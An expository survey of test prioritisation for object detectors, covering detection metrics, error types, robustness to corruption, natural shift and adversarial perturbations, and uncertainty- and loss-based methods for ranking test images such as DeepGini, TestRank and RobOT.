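# Prioritising test instances to make object detectors more robust

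## Object detectors, their errors and the ordering of tests

Test prioritisation for object detectors orders unlabelled images, or the individual detections a model makes in them, so that people first label those the model has most likely got wrong. An object detector finds and names the objects in an image; self-driving cars, robots and monitoring systems depend on them. Testing a detector means comparing its output with the correct labels, which most images do not yet have. Software engineers have ordered ordinary test suites for decades. Researchers later applied the idea to neural networks, at first mostly classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. *Prioritizing Testing Instances to Enhance the Robustness of Object Detection Systems* (2023) introduced DeepView, a tool that ranks individual detections, on the grounds that classification and detection differ too much for classifier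 methods to transfer easily. The two tasks differ mainly in their output and in the number of ways a model can be wrong.

### What a detector returns

An object detector takes a colour image, a grid of pixels with three values each, and outputs a list of detections. *An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors* (Yue, 2023) represents each detection as a box, defined by the coordinates of its centre, its height and its width, and a category with a confidence score. The number of detections may differ from the number of objects in the image, so a detector may return two detections or nine for a street with three cyclists.

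Whether a detection has found its object depends on how much the predicted box overlaps the object's labelled box. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted sideways by 50, they share 5,000 square pixels and together cover 15,000. The IoU is 0.33, so the detection fails the usual threshold of 0.5 even though it covers half the object. That threshold allows a sideways shift of about 33 pixels for boxes this size, but less than 7 for boxes 20 pixels wide.

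Most detectors produce several boxes around each object, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. NMS keeps the most confident detection, deletes every other detection of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the most confident remaining detection until it has processed the whole list. A high limit can leave duplicates. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.5 as the usual limit and attributes the many duplicates left by one detector, FCOS, to its limit of 0.6. If the limit is too low, NMS can delete correct boxes, for example when two people stand close together and the box around one overlaps the box around the other. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) adds that NMS takes time and can give unstable results in crowded scenes such as aerial photographs.

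Detectors come in three main designs. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions likely to hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet and the YOLO series, skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes densely across the whole image. Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR, return a fixed-size set of predictions. They need no NMS because training pairs each object with exactly one prediction. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS, but that YOLOv10 and their own YOLO26 can run without it, using an output branch that learns to give a single prediction per object.

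### Precision, recall and mean average precision

To score a detector, an evaluator goes through all its detections of one class, across all images, in order of confidence. A detection is correct if its IoU with an object of that class reaches the threshold and no other detection has already been matched to that object. Otherwise it is a false positive. Published explanations of this procedure disagree, as Borji (2020) complains in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*. When several detections could match the same object, Borji and Yue choose the most confident one, while Bolya and colleagues describe choosing the one with the largest overlap.

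Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector found. Suppose a test set contains four cars and the detector returns five detections, ranked by confidence, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. After each successive detection, precision is 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.6, and recall is 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after an adjustment that stops precision from rising as recall grows. In this example, AP is 0.69. If one of the two false positives had ranked first, followed by the three correct detections, AP would have been 0.56, because a false positive lowers AP more when it ranks above correct detections.

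Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. COCO, a widely used photo benchmark with 80 object categories, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Raising the threshold can lower AP sharply. Bolya and colleagues scored one set of detections from Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and got an AP of 61.7 (out of 100) at a threshold of 0.5, 49.7 at 0.7 and 12.0 at 0.9. For scale, YOLO26's developers, Jocher and colleagues, report between 40.9 and 57.5 mAP on COCO for its five sizes.

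mAP also needs a confidence value for every box, which some models that can draw boxes do not supply. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) could not apply mAP directly for this reason and counted errors by type instead.

### The types of error

Those error types come from TIDE, a toolbox that Bolya and colleagues built because a single average does not show what went wrong. TIDE sorts errors by class and by the detection's highest IoU with any object.

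| Error | What happened | Highest IoU with an object |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | The box fits an object but the name is wrong | 0.5 or more |
| Misplaced box | The name is right but the box is too far off | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| False detection | The box lies on background | Below 0.1 |
| Duplicate | A more confident detection has already claimed the object | 0.5 or more |
| Missed object | No detection accounts for the object | None |

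A sixth type covers detections with both the wrong class and a misplaced box. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji, 2026) applied the six types, with the same two IoU limits, to a detector of malaria parasites in blood smears.

Error counts are a poor measure of how much each type of error matters, so Bolya and colleagues correct all errors of one type, leave the rest alone, and record how far AP rises. For Mask R-CNN on COCO, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, correcting missed objects adds 7.0 points, misplaced boxes 6.2, false detections 4.1, wrong classes 3.3 and duplicates 0.2. Borji instead corrected error types cumulatively and found that confusion with the background or with other classes mattered most, followed by missed objects. Bolya and colleagues object that cumulative correction inflates the importance of whichever type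 is corrected last, but this does not explain Borji's result, since he corrected the confusions first. His result might be partly due to a change in thresholds, since his starting score averages over ten IoU thresholds while his corrections use 0.5.

These error types describe the detector's output, not the cause of the error. According to *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), the errors that TIDE categorises as misplaced boxes come mainly from the detector's classification component. Some confident detections are counted as errors only because the labels are wrong.

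### Why boxes cost more than labels

Labelling an image for a detector takes more work than labelling it for a classifier, which only requires picking one category. The annotator has to find every object of every listed class, draw a tight box around each and name it. If an object has no box, a correct detection of it would be counted as false. Borji counts 36,781 boxes in the 5,000 images of the COCO validation set, a little over seven per image. The test set of PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, has 14,976 boxes in 4,952 images, about three per image. A labelling budget of 500 images can therefore require very different amounts of work, depending on the images.

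Checking labels makes labelling more expensive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that several annotators usually cross-check each label, and that fields such as medical diagnosis need specialists to do it.

### Putting tests in order

Test prioritisation tries to order a set of unlabelled tests so that the failures come early. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) states the central constraint, that the ranking must be based only on the model and the inputs. According to *FAST* (2024), the purpose is that whenever testing stops, the tests already run should have exposed as many faults as possible. In practice, a method scores each test by how likely the model is to fail on it, then sorts the tests by score.

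Test selection, unlike prioritisation, picks a subset that fits a labelling budget and drops the rest. Any ranking can serve as a selection, since the tester can label from the top until the budget runs out, but not every selection method produces a ranking. Li and colleagues had to leave two selection methods out of their ranking experiments because neither produces a complete order. The advantage of selection is that it can judge the subset as a whole. DATIS, one of the two excluded methods, ranks the inputs and then removes redundant ones, whereas the top of a plain ranking may consist of near-copies of one failure. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) treats the ranking only as a means of choosing the subset for a given budget.

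All of these definitions come from work on classifiers, where a fault is simply a predicted label that differs from the true one. A detector can find six objects in an image correctly and miss a seventh, so testers have to decide whether that image counts as a failure. This decision is linked to the choice of test instance, the unit that a method ranks, which can be a whole image or one detection within it. Ranking detections saves labelling effort on the parts of an image that look safe, but it leaves out missed objects because they have no detection to rank.

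### Scoring an order

The standard score for a ranking is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). With N tests, M faults among them, and TF₁ to TFₘ as the positions at which the faults turn up (the last subscript standing for M), the formula is

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (N × M) + 1 / (2N)

If 10 tests reveal 3 faults, at positions 1, 2 and 4, the positions add up to 7 and APFD is 1 − 7/30 + 1/20, or 0.82. If the faults are at positions 3, 6 and 9, the sum is 18 and APFD is 0.45. A random order has an average APFD of 0.5.

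APFD for these ten tests can only range from 0.15 to 0.85, although Li and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1. The highest score comes from putting the faults at positions 1, 2 and 3. In general, the maximum for M faults in N tests is 1 − M/(2N), so it falls as the model's failure rate rises. One of the classifiers that Li and colleagues tested is right on 80.3% of its images, so APFD on that set cannot exceed about 0.90. APFD values from test sets with different failure rates are therefore not directly comparable.

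APFD also scores the whole list, but few testers label all of it. Test-relative coverage instead scores only the tests labelled within a fixed budget. It divides the number of faults among those tests by the largest number possible, which is the smaller of the budget and the total number of faults. With a budget of 3 in the example above, the first order yields two faults and scores 0.67, while the second yields one and scores 0.33. With a budget of 5, the first order scores 1 and the second still scores 0.33.

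*TestRank* (2021), which proposed the same formula under another name, explains the choice of denominator with a larger example. Of 10,000 unlabelled inputs, 2,000 make the model fail, and the budget is 100. A perfect method finds 100 faults and a useless one finds none. As a share of all faults, their scores are only 5% and 0%, whereas test-relative coverage gives them 100% and 0%. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use it for budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the test set, which are closer to what a team could label than the whole set.

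APFD requires the position of every fault, so researchers can compute it only on data that already have labels. Test-relative coverage is better suited to a team with a small budget and many faults, because when the budget is below the total number of faults, the score is the share of labelled tests that were failures.

The failures come from two kinds of input. A hard instance is likely to make the detector err for ordinary reasons, such as fog, blur, sensor noise or an unusual scene, whether a camera recorded these conditions or a tester simulated them. An adversarial instance is deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make the detector err.

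## How detectors fail on corrupted, unfamiliar and adversarial images

Researchers measure a detector's robustness by comparing its accuracy on ordinary images with its accuracy on images that differ in a specified way. Corruption, such as noise or blur, degrades the image without changing the scene. A natural shift replaces the test images with real ones that look unlike the training data, such as drawings or photographs taken in heavy snow. An adversarial change is made deliberately to make the detector fail. Researchers have tested Faster R-CNN on all three. It loses about half its accuracy to corruption, slightly more to natural shift, and almost all of it to an adversarial change too small for people to see.

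### Corruption

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, built what became the standard corruption test. They adapted 15 corruptions from a benchmark for classifiers. These cover noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. They applied each corruption at five severities to the test images of PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. This gives 75 damaged copies of each test set, all with the original labels. Developers are not supposed to train on any of the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector copes with damage it has not seen.

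The benchmark has two scores. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the detector's accuracy P over every corruption c and severity s:

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of clean accuracy that remains:

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

Faster R-CNN scored 36.3 mAP on clean COCO images and 18.2 on corrupted ones, a relative performance under corruption (rPC) of 50.2%. Its rPC was 60.4% on PASCAL VOC, where performance was measured by the more lenient AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 33.4% on Cityscapes, which contains many small objects.

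Most of the variation between models came from the backbone, the network that turns pixels into features for the rest of the detector. Michaelis and colleagues compared larger backbones with more elaborate heads, the parts that predict boxes and classes. Of two models with almost the same clean accuracy, Faster R-CNN with a larger backbone scored 40.1 on clean images and 22.3 on corrupted ones, while Cascade R-CNN, with the original backbone and a better head, scored 40.4 and 20.1. Comparing rPC, the fraction of clean accuracy a model keeps on corrupted images, can mislead when the models differ in clean accuracy, because Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points with every backbone they tried, and a fixed loss gives the more accurate model a higher rPC.

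The size of a pixel change is a poor predictor of how much it harms detection. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but preserve its local structure, and detectors still perform fairly well on them. Impulse noise alters only a few pixels but has a drastic effect. Across the corruptions on PASCAL VOC, Michaelis and colleagues found a weak tendency for larger pixel changes to do less harm (a correlation of 0.45 between change size and rPC).

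Their tests on real driving footage showed smaller losses in accuracy. A detector trained only on clear weather scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The rain result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. A detector trained on daytime images fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night. Only the thickest level of a realistic fog simulation nearly halved accuracy, from 36.4 to 18.7.

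*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) shows that the newer detectors YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, a transformer model, still lose mAP steadily on COCO as corruption severity rises. *GramLoop* (2026) still uses the 15 corruptions, along with 17 newer perturbations modelled on real-world conditions, to test a detector built on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision backbone.

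The most detailed recent measurements are of open-vocabulary detectors, which take category names as text, so they can look for classes absent from their training labels. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six families of these detectors on COCO images that were pixelated, blurred or distorted with simulated air turbulence. Under pixelation, the large version of YOLO-World, which has a convolutional backbone, fell from 45.4 mAP to 10.1, keeping 22% of its accuracy. GLIP-T, which has a small transformer backbone, kept 56%. The smallest version of GLEE, with a convolutional backbone, kept 50%, and the largest, with a transformer backbone, kept 84%.

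These results support the 2019 finding about backbones. All but three of the 23 detectors kept shares of their accuracy similar to those of detectors with similar backbones, even when the rest of their design differed. The amount of pretraining data was only weakly related to robustness, and the text input did little to make up for degraded visual features.

Robustness depends on the images as well as the model. Pathak and colleagues found that pixelation affected the detection of objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels much less than that of objects below 32 by 32. Almost every detector did well when an image held a single object, but robustness fell once there were more than three. Overlap between objects made hardly any difference. These effects of object size and number explain why detectors look nearly twice as robust on ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller datasets, as on COCO. Half of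 the images in ODinW-13 hold one object, compared with 12% in COCO, and about 10% of its objects are very small, compared with 42% in COCO. A benchmark of large, isolated objects can therefore hide most of the failures that would occur on images from a street camera.

### Natural shift

Synthetic corruption cannot change an object's pose, shape or material. For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore collected 6,782 images from the internet and labelled 26,624 objects in them, using COCO's categories. The images fall into six domains: weather, painting, handmade objects (such as origami and toys), cartoon, tattoo and sketch. Mao, Chen and colleagues report that a Faster R-CNN detector loses 55.7% of its accuracy on this set, though their detailed results (37.4 mAP on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O) give a loss of 56.1%.

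That average covers very different results. The same detector scored 25.1 on weather, 23.3 on paintings, 16.3 on handmade objects, 13.9 on cartoons, 10.1 on tattoos and 9.8 on sketches. The weather score is the relevant one for a self-driving car, and it represents a loss of about a third. Some of that drop may come from harder scenes, because these photographs are different from those in COCO. The corruption benchmark avoids this problem by comparing damaged and undamaged versions of the same image.

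More accurate detectors usually do better on COCO-O too, so Mao and colleagues subtract the score that a detector's ordinary accuracy predicts. They fitted a line to 11 classic detectors and defined effective robustness as

ER = mAP(COCO-O) − 0.45 × mAP(COCO)

A positive ER means that the detector does better than the trend. For Faster R-CNN, changing the neck, which merges features from different scales, gave values between −2.00 and −0.13, and the best alternative head reached +0.62. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with PVTv2-B2, a newer transformer, raised ER from −0.41 to +4.33 and accuracy on COCO-O from 16.4 to 24.9. DETR-type detectors did worse than the trend, and DETR itself scored −1.82. Mao and colleagues suspected that DETR's learned way of locating objects depends too heavily on its training data, but they did not establish the cause.

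Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RT-DETR-World*, give COCO-O results for recent fast open-vocabulary detectors, including their own. The spread is now enormous:

| Detector | Backbone | mAP on COCO | mAP on COCO-O | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-S | YOLOv8-S | 38.2 | 11.9 | 31% |
| YOLO-World-L | YOLOv8-L | 46.0 | 27.3 | 59% |
| YOLOE-L | YOLOv11-L | 45.1 | 18.8 | 42% |
| OV-DEIM-S | ViT-T | 40.8 | 24.4 | 60% |
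| OV-DEIM-L | ViT-S | 45.9 | 43.3 | 94% |
| RT-DETR-World-S | DINOv3 ViT-S | 43.0 | 34.9 | 81% |
| RT-DETR-World-B | DINOv3 ViT-B | 47.2 | 46.2 | 98% |

YOLOE-L, which has a convolutional backbone, scores nearly 8 points higher than Faster R-CNN on COCO but, like Faster R-CNN, loses more than half its accuracy. The finding that DETR-type detectors are less robust no longer holds in general, since the most robust detectors in the comparison are among the OV-DEIM and RT-DETR-World models, which are of that type. The finding about backbones has held up better. The versions of RT-DETR-World share their training data and all of their design except the backbone, and moving from the smallest backbone to the largest adds 4.2 points on COCO but 11.3 on COCO-O.

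The strongest results are harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues warned in 2023 that large pretrained models may do well because they have already seen drawings and cartoons, and the same doubt applies to any backbone pretrained on a huge collection of images. COCO-O may no longer be unfamiliar to such a model. If so, the 98% figure reflects broad training data and is weak evidence of how the detector would handle something truly new. Zhang and colleagues also took most of their rivals' scores from earlier publications, so small differences in the table mean little.

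### Adversarial change

An attacker looks for the change that does the most harm within a limit. If x is the image, δ the change, f the detector and y the correct boxes and classes, the attacker's problem is

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that rises as the detector's output moves away from the correct answer and that training normally pushes down. The limit ε caps how far any single pixel value may move. For a classifier, L measures only whether the label is right. For a detector with K labelled objects it has two parts for each one:

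L = Σ_k [class loss for object k + box loss for object k]

An attacker can target the class, the position of the box or both. Moving the box is enough to cause a failure, because it lowers the IoU. A detector reports a box only when its confidence is above a threshold, so an attacker can also make it miss a real object by lowering the confidence, or report an object on an empty stretch of road by raising it.

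In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) tested detectors on COCO against an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and can change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255. Attacking only the class loss cut AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 62.2 to 0.1 for Faster R-CNN, from 60.9 to 1.4 for the one-stage detector FCOS, and from 61.9 to 0.2 for the transformer DN-DETR. Attacking only the boxes cut AP to 0.1, 4.8 and 6.4 respectively. For all three detectors, the attacks mainly caused missed objects and false detections on background.

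Transformer detectors remain vulnerable in more recent tests. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) cites an earlier attack that reduces DETR to 4.1 mAP with a limit about twice as large. But in the paper's own experiments, attacks built on a substitute model had little effect on DETR, which fits earlier evidence that attacks on convolutional detectors transfer poorly to the DETR family. Li, Chen and Hu found that adversarial images transfer more easily between detectors that share a backbone than between those that share a head. The near-zero scores are therefore a worst case, and an attacker who doesn't know the model may achieve much less.

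Adversarial patches are plainly visible and can have any colours, but they cover only a limited area, such as the front of a shirt. Small whole-image changes instead alter every pixel by an amount nobody can see. Patches are the more practical threat to a street camera because an attacker can print one and does not need access to the image file.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested patches on eleven current models using photographs of a single person. Covering part of a person can defeat a detector without any attack, so they first put a plain grey square in the same place and counted only the images in which the model still found the person. They then recorded how often the adversarial patch made the model fail, and whether it returned no box, a box around the patch or a box somewhere else. The figures are percentages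 of the counted images:

| Detector | All failures | No box | Box on patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| Grounding DINO (base) | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |

Liang, Luo and Yuan inserted the patches digitally, and printing, folds in the cloth and distance might weaken physical ones. When YOLO11s fails, it usually returns no box, so a method that ranks individual detections would miss most of these failures. The type of failure also depends on the scene. On driving images from the Waymo dataset, the tiny Grounding DINO failed about as often as before (62.1%), but only 8.8% of the images had no box and 53.3% had a box in the wrong place.

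### Whether robustness carries over

Training against one kind of change sometimes helps with another. Michaelis and colleagues added a copy of every training image repainted in the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Faster R-CNN's mPC on COCO rose from 18.2 to 20.4, although none of the 15 corruptions appeared in training, while its score on clean images fell by 1.7 points. The same method raised accuracy in the thickest simulated fog from 18.7 to 26.2 and at night from 21.5 to 22.5. Mao and colleagues found that it also raised Faster R-CNN's score on COCO-O from 16.4 to 20.4. COCO-O contains paintings, cartoons and sketches, so the repainted training images probably resemble part of that test. The fog result is better evidence that the training helps with other kinds of change, because fog looks nothing like a painting.

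Training on a particular corruption seems to transfer less well. Michaelis and colleagues cite work on classifiers in which fine-tuning on one type of distortion did not improve performance on others. Retraining a detector on blurred images may therefore not make it more robust to noise.

There is little good evidence on how adversarial robustness affects detectors under natural shift. Mao and colleagues tested RobustDet, a version of the one-stage detector SSD trained on adversarial images, and concluded that such detectors generalise poorly. RobustDet scored 13.7 on COCO-O, against 18.7 for ordinary SSD. But it also scored lower on COCO, with 31.0 against 42.0, so both detectors kept about 44% of their COCO accuracy on COCO-O. It is also doubtful that RobustDet was robust to attack. Li, Chen and Hu re-tested the method on PASCAL VOC with a stronger attack and got an AP of 0.7, where its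 developers had claimed 41.5. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how real adversarial robustness would affect accuracy on unfamiliar images. Det-AdvProp, which uses adversarial images in training to improve ordinary accuracy, raised EfficientDet's COCO-O score slightly, from 22.0 to 22.9.

Training a detector against one form of attack also gives incomplete protection against the other. *PBCAT* (2025) compares FCOS detectors under a patch attack on photographs of pedestrians. The detector trained with patches reached an AP of 58.0 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 29.9 for the one trained on small whole-image changes. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) concludes that even adversarial training on patches does not sufficiently protect YOLOv10 by itself when the attacker keeps computing new patches against the retrained detector.

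Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, two open-vocabulary detectors, ranked differently in two robustness tests. When Pathak and colleagues pixelated images, Grounding DINO kept 60% of its accuracy and no version of YOLO-World kept more than 27%. When Liang and colleagues attacked the detectors with adversarial patches, YOLO-World failed on 18.2% of images and the tiny version of Grounding DINO failed on 63.6%. YOLO-World's advantage might partly reflect a weaker attack, since a patch's effectiveness depends on how well it was optimised.

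## Ranking tests by a classifier's uncertainty

Methods that rank a detector's tests either build on scores for image classifiers or are compared with them in experiments. A classifier gives each image a set of class probabilities that add up to 1 and predicts the class with the highest one. The simplest scores use only these probabilities. If two or three classes have similar probabilities, the prediction is more likely to be wrong, so the image should go to the annotators early.

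### DeepGini

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed what became a common baseline for later methods. For an image t with probabilities p₁ to p_N over N classes, the score is

ξ(t) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

The sum in brackets is the chance that two classes drawn at random according to these probabilities are the same, so the score is the chance that they differ. An image with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62. An image with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025), or 0.185, so it ranks lower. The score is highest when all the probabilities are equal, at 0.67 for three classes and 0.9 for ten. Entropy, an older measure of uncertainty, peaks at the same point and is almost equivalent, but Feng and colleagues preferred squares because they are simpler to compute than logarithms.

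The tester has to run the classifier on every image before ranking them, but this takes little effort compared with labelling. Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on eight combinations of classifier and dataset, all with small images such as handwritten digits, house numbers and clothes. They rescaled APFD so that the best possible order scores 1 and the worst 0, which means their figures are not comparable with ordinary APFD values. On the MNIST digits, DeepGini scored 0.984, and 0.991 after they added adversarial images to the set.

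Feng and colleagues' retraining experiment used only adversarial images, because the classifiers already did too well on ordinary ones to show much improvement. They split the images in half, added the top-ranked 10% of one half to the training data, and measured accuracy on the other half. Average accuracy was 0.96 with DeepGini and between 0.83 and 0.85 with the rival criteria. Every image made the original classifier fail, so DeepGini's advantage must have come from which failures it picked, not how many. The comparison did not include random selection, so it does not show how much of the improvement a random 10% of the adversarial images would have produced.

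### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

Those experiments compared DeepGini with methods adapted from ordinary software testing, where testers try to run every part of a program at least once. Neuron coverage applies this idea to the neurons in a network. An image covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a set threshold. A tester can rank images by the share of neurons each one covers, or repeatedly pick the image that covers the most neurons not yet covered.

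The second approach soon runs out of uncovered neurons. In the MNIST experiment by Feng and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.75, 22 of the 10,000 images covered every neuron that the whole set could cover. The resulting order scored 0.384, worse than the 0.5 expected from a random order. Some variants cannot distinguish between individual images. Top-k coverage, for example, counts the k most active neurons in each layer, so every image gets the same count.

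The reported score for top-k coverage, 0.023, is hard to interpret. The first 86 images reached the maximum coverage and all the others were tied, so a random order of the tied images should have scored about 0.5. The reported score probably reflects the order of the tied images in the experiment.

Surprise adequacy measures how much a test image differs from the training data by comparing the neuron outputs they produce in the network. One version estimates how likely the test image's outputs are, given those from the training images, and the other measures the distance between them. Feng and colleagues tested surprise only as a form of coverage. They divided the range of surprise values into buckets and counted how many a set of images filled, which gave a score of 0.658 on MNIST. Each image fills exactly one bucket, however surprising it is, so this experiment did not test the more obvious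 approach of labelling the most surprising images first.

### Failures far from the decision boundary

DeepGini ranks images near the decision boundary first, because two or more classes have similar probabilities there. *TestRank* argues that a well-trained classifier gets many of these images right. The classifier can also be confidently wrong about images far from the boundary, for instance because it had too little training data of that kind, and DeepGini ranks those images last.

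TestRank therefore uses images that people have already labelled, on the assumption that a classifier is likely to fail on images similar to its earlier failures. It works in four steps:

1. A separate network, which learns without labels, turns every image into a list of features.
2. The method links each image to the labelled images whose features are most similar, 100 of them in the main experiments.
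3. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, learns from the labelled images to predict whether the classifier gets an image wrong.
4. A small final network combines the result with the classifier's own raw outputs and estimates the probability of failure, which sets the order.

The researchers compared this with DeepGini and with ranking by distance-based surprise. The scores below are test-relative coverage in per cent, averaged over budgets smaller than the number of failures. The "uneven" classifiers were trained on images drawn unevenly from the classes.

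| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy (%) | Random | Surprise | DeepGini | TestRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 70.1 | 30.2 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 68.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 | 71.2 | 85.5 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.2 | 10.2 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 66.1 |
| SVHN | Uneven | 81.6 | 23.4 | 69.3 | 81.7 | 95.3 |
| STL10 | Ordinary | 54.8 | 39.3 | 64.6 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| STL10 | Uneven | 53.6 | 46.1 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 88.7 |

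Surprise does far better than random when it ranks images directly, although DeepGini beats it in every row. TestRank's lead over DeepGini is largest for the uneven classifiers. One of them had too little training data for two classes, and many of its failures fell in those classes. Such clusters are easy to find from earlier failures. The lead nearly disappears for accurate classifiers with ordinary training data. For a MobileNet classifier with 96.6% accuracy on SVHN, TestRank scored 61.9 and DeepGini 62.6.

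These scores don't reflect the labelled data and running time that TestRank needs. On CIFAR-10, it learned from 8,000 test images that already had labels, while DeepGini needs none, and it took 747 seconds, compared with 9 for DeepGini. TestRank suits a team that has tested the same model before, provided that the earlier tests resemble the new ones. If the earlier tests are badly biased, the failures it finds will lack variety.

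### Choosing adversarial instances

A small adversarial change does not alter an image's true label, so an adversarial instance made from a labelled image needs no new labelling. The tester still has to decide which instances are worth retraining on. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue in *RobOT* that uncertainty is a poor guide to this choice and that the loss is a better one.

DeepGini and the loss can rank images in opposite orders. The usual loss for a classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Suppose the second class is correct for both images scored earlier. The image with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of 1.2, and the one with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. DeepGini ranks the first image higher, although the second is the worse error.

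Losses vary a lot between starting images, so Wang and colleagues mainly use a measure of whether an attack has reached the highest loss available near its starting image. For a test x and a maximum change of ε, it is

FOL(x) = ε × ‖∇L(x)‖₂

The gradient ∇L(x) shows how steeply the loss L changes around x. A value near zero means that the loss has levelled off and the attack can achieve little more. The two selection strategies both deliberately mix strong and weak attacks. One takes equal numbers of tests from the top and bottom of the ranking by this value. The other divides the range of values into equal sections and samples the same number of tests from each.

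Wang and colleagues used four methods to generate adversarial images for four small-image datasets. They retrained each classifier on a selected 1% to 10% of these images and tested it on 20,000 new adversarial images. Their selection strategies beat DeepGini in all but one case. The average gain in robustness was 30% to 85% larger than DeepGini's, depending on how they generated the images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.7 points.

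The results also show that more failures do not necessarily make better training data. In 20 minutes, a generator guided by neuron coverage produced an average of 17,864 tests per dataset, while one guided by the loss measure produced 13,667. But retraining on the loss-guided tests gave greater robustness, 51.1% compared with 34.2%.

The comparison with DeepGini is not entirely fair, because DeepGini ranks unlabelled images and a loss can't be computed without the correct label. The comparison also leaves out random selection, which matters because a strategy that samples evenly across the range might do well largely through the variety of its images.

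Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, rank adversarial instances for testers who can see a classifier's labels but not its probabilities. They train a small stand-in network to copy those labels, repeatedly adding altered images on which the two networks disagree. Then they make 100 or more damaged copies of the stand-in, for example by adding noise to its weights. An image moves to the front of the ranking if many copies label it differently from the stand-in, because they hypothesise that the original classifier is likely to get it wrong. They use a statistical test to stop checking an image once enough copies have agreed or disagreed with the stand-in.

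This method came first in 12 of 24 settings when judged by test-relative coverage. Its APFD was between 0.49 and 0.51 in all 24, about what a random order would score. These results do not support Rahman and Eisty's claim that the method consistently beats existing ones.

The coverage figures are also doubtful. Random selection scored about 0.77 or more in every setting, although the classifiers failed on only 25% to 42% of the images. Random selection could score that high only if the selected sets contained most of the images, which would leave little room for any method to do better. Two of the reported coverage values are above 1, which is impossible for this measure.

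The retraining results are also mixed. For one classifier, VGG-16, on digits altered with one type of attack, retraining on the selected images lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points, while retraining on randomly selected images raised it by 14 to 19 points.

### Two methods from 2026

Li and colleagues' method, DuFP, covers both kinds of failure that *TestRank* described. It gives an image one score for ambiguity, which is high when the image lies between two classes, and another for atypicality, which is high when the image is unlike the training images of the predicted class.

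Both scores depend on how densely the training images of each class surround the test image, using features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. For each class c, DuFP finds the radius r_c that takes in a fixed share η of that class's training images. The estimated density at a test image with features z is

f(z | c) = η / (V_d × r_c(z)^d)

where d is the number of features and V_d is a constant for that number. With two features, if the radius for dogs is twice the radius for cats, the density of cats is four times as high. If both classes are equally common, the image has an 80% chance of being a cat.

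If both radii were ten times larger, the chance would still be 80%, although the image would be far from the training images of both classes. An ambiguity score that compares the two classes would not change. The atypicality score would rise, because the density of cats around the image would fall to a hundredth of what it was.

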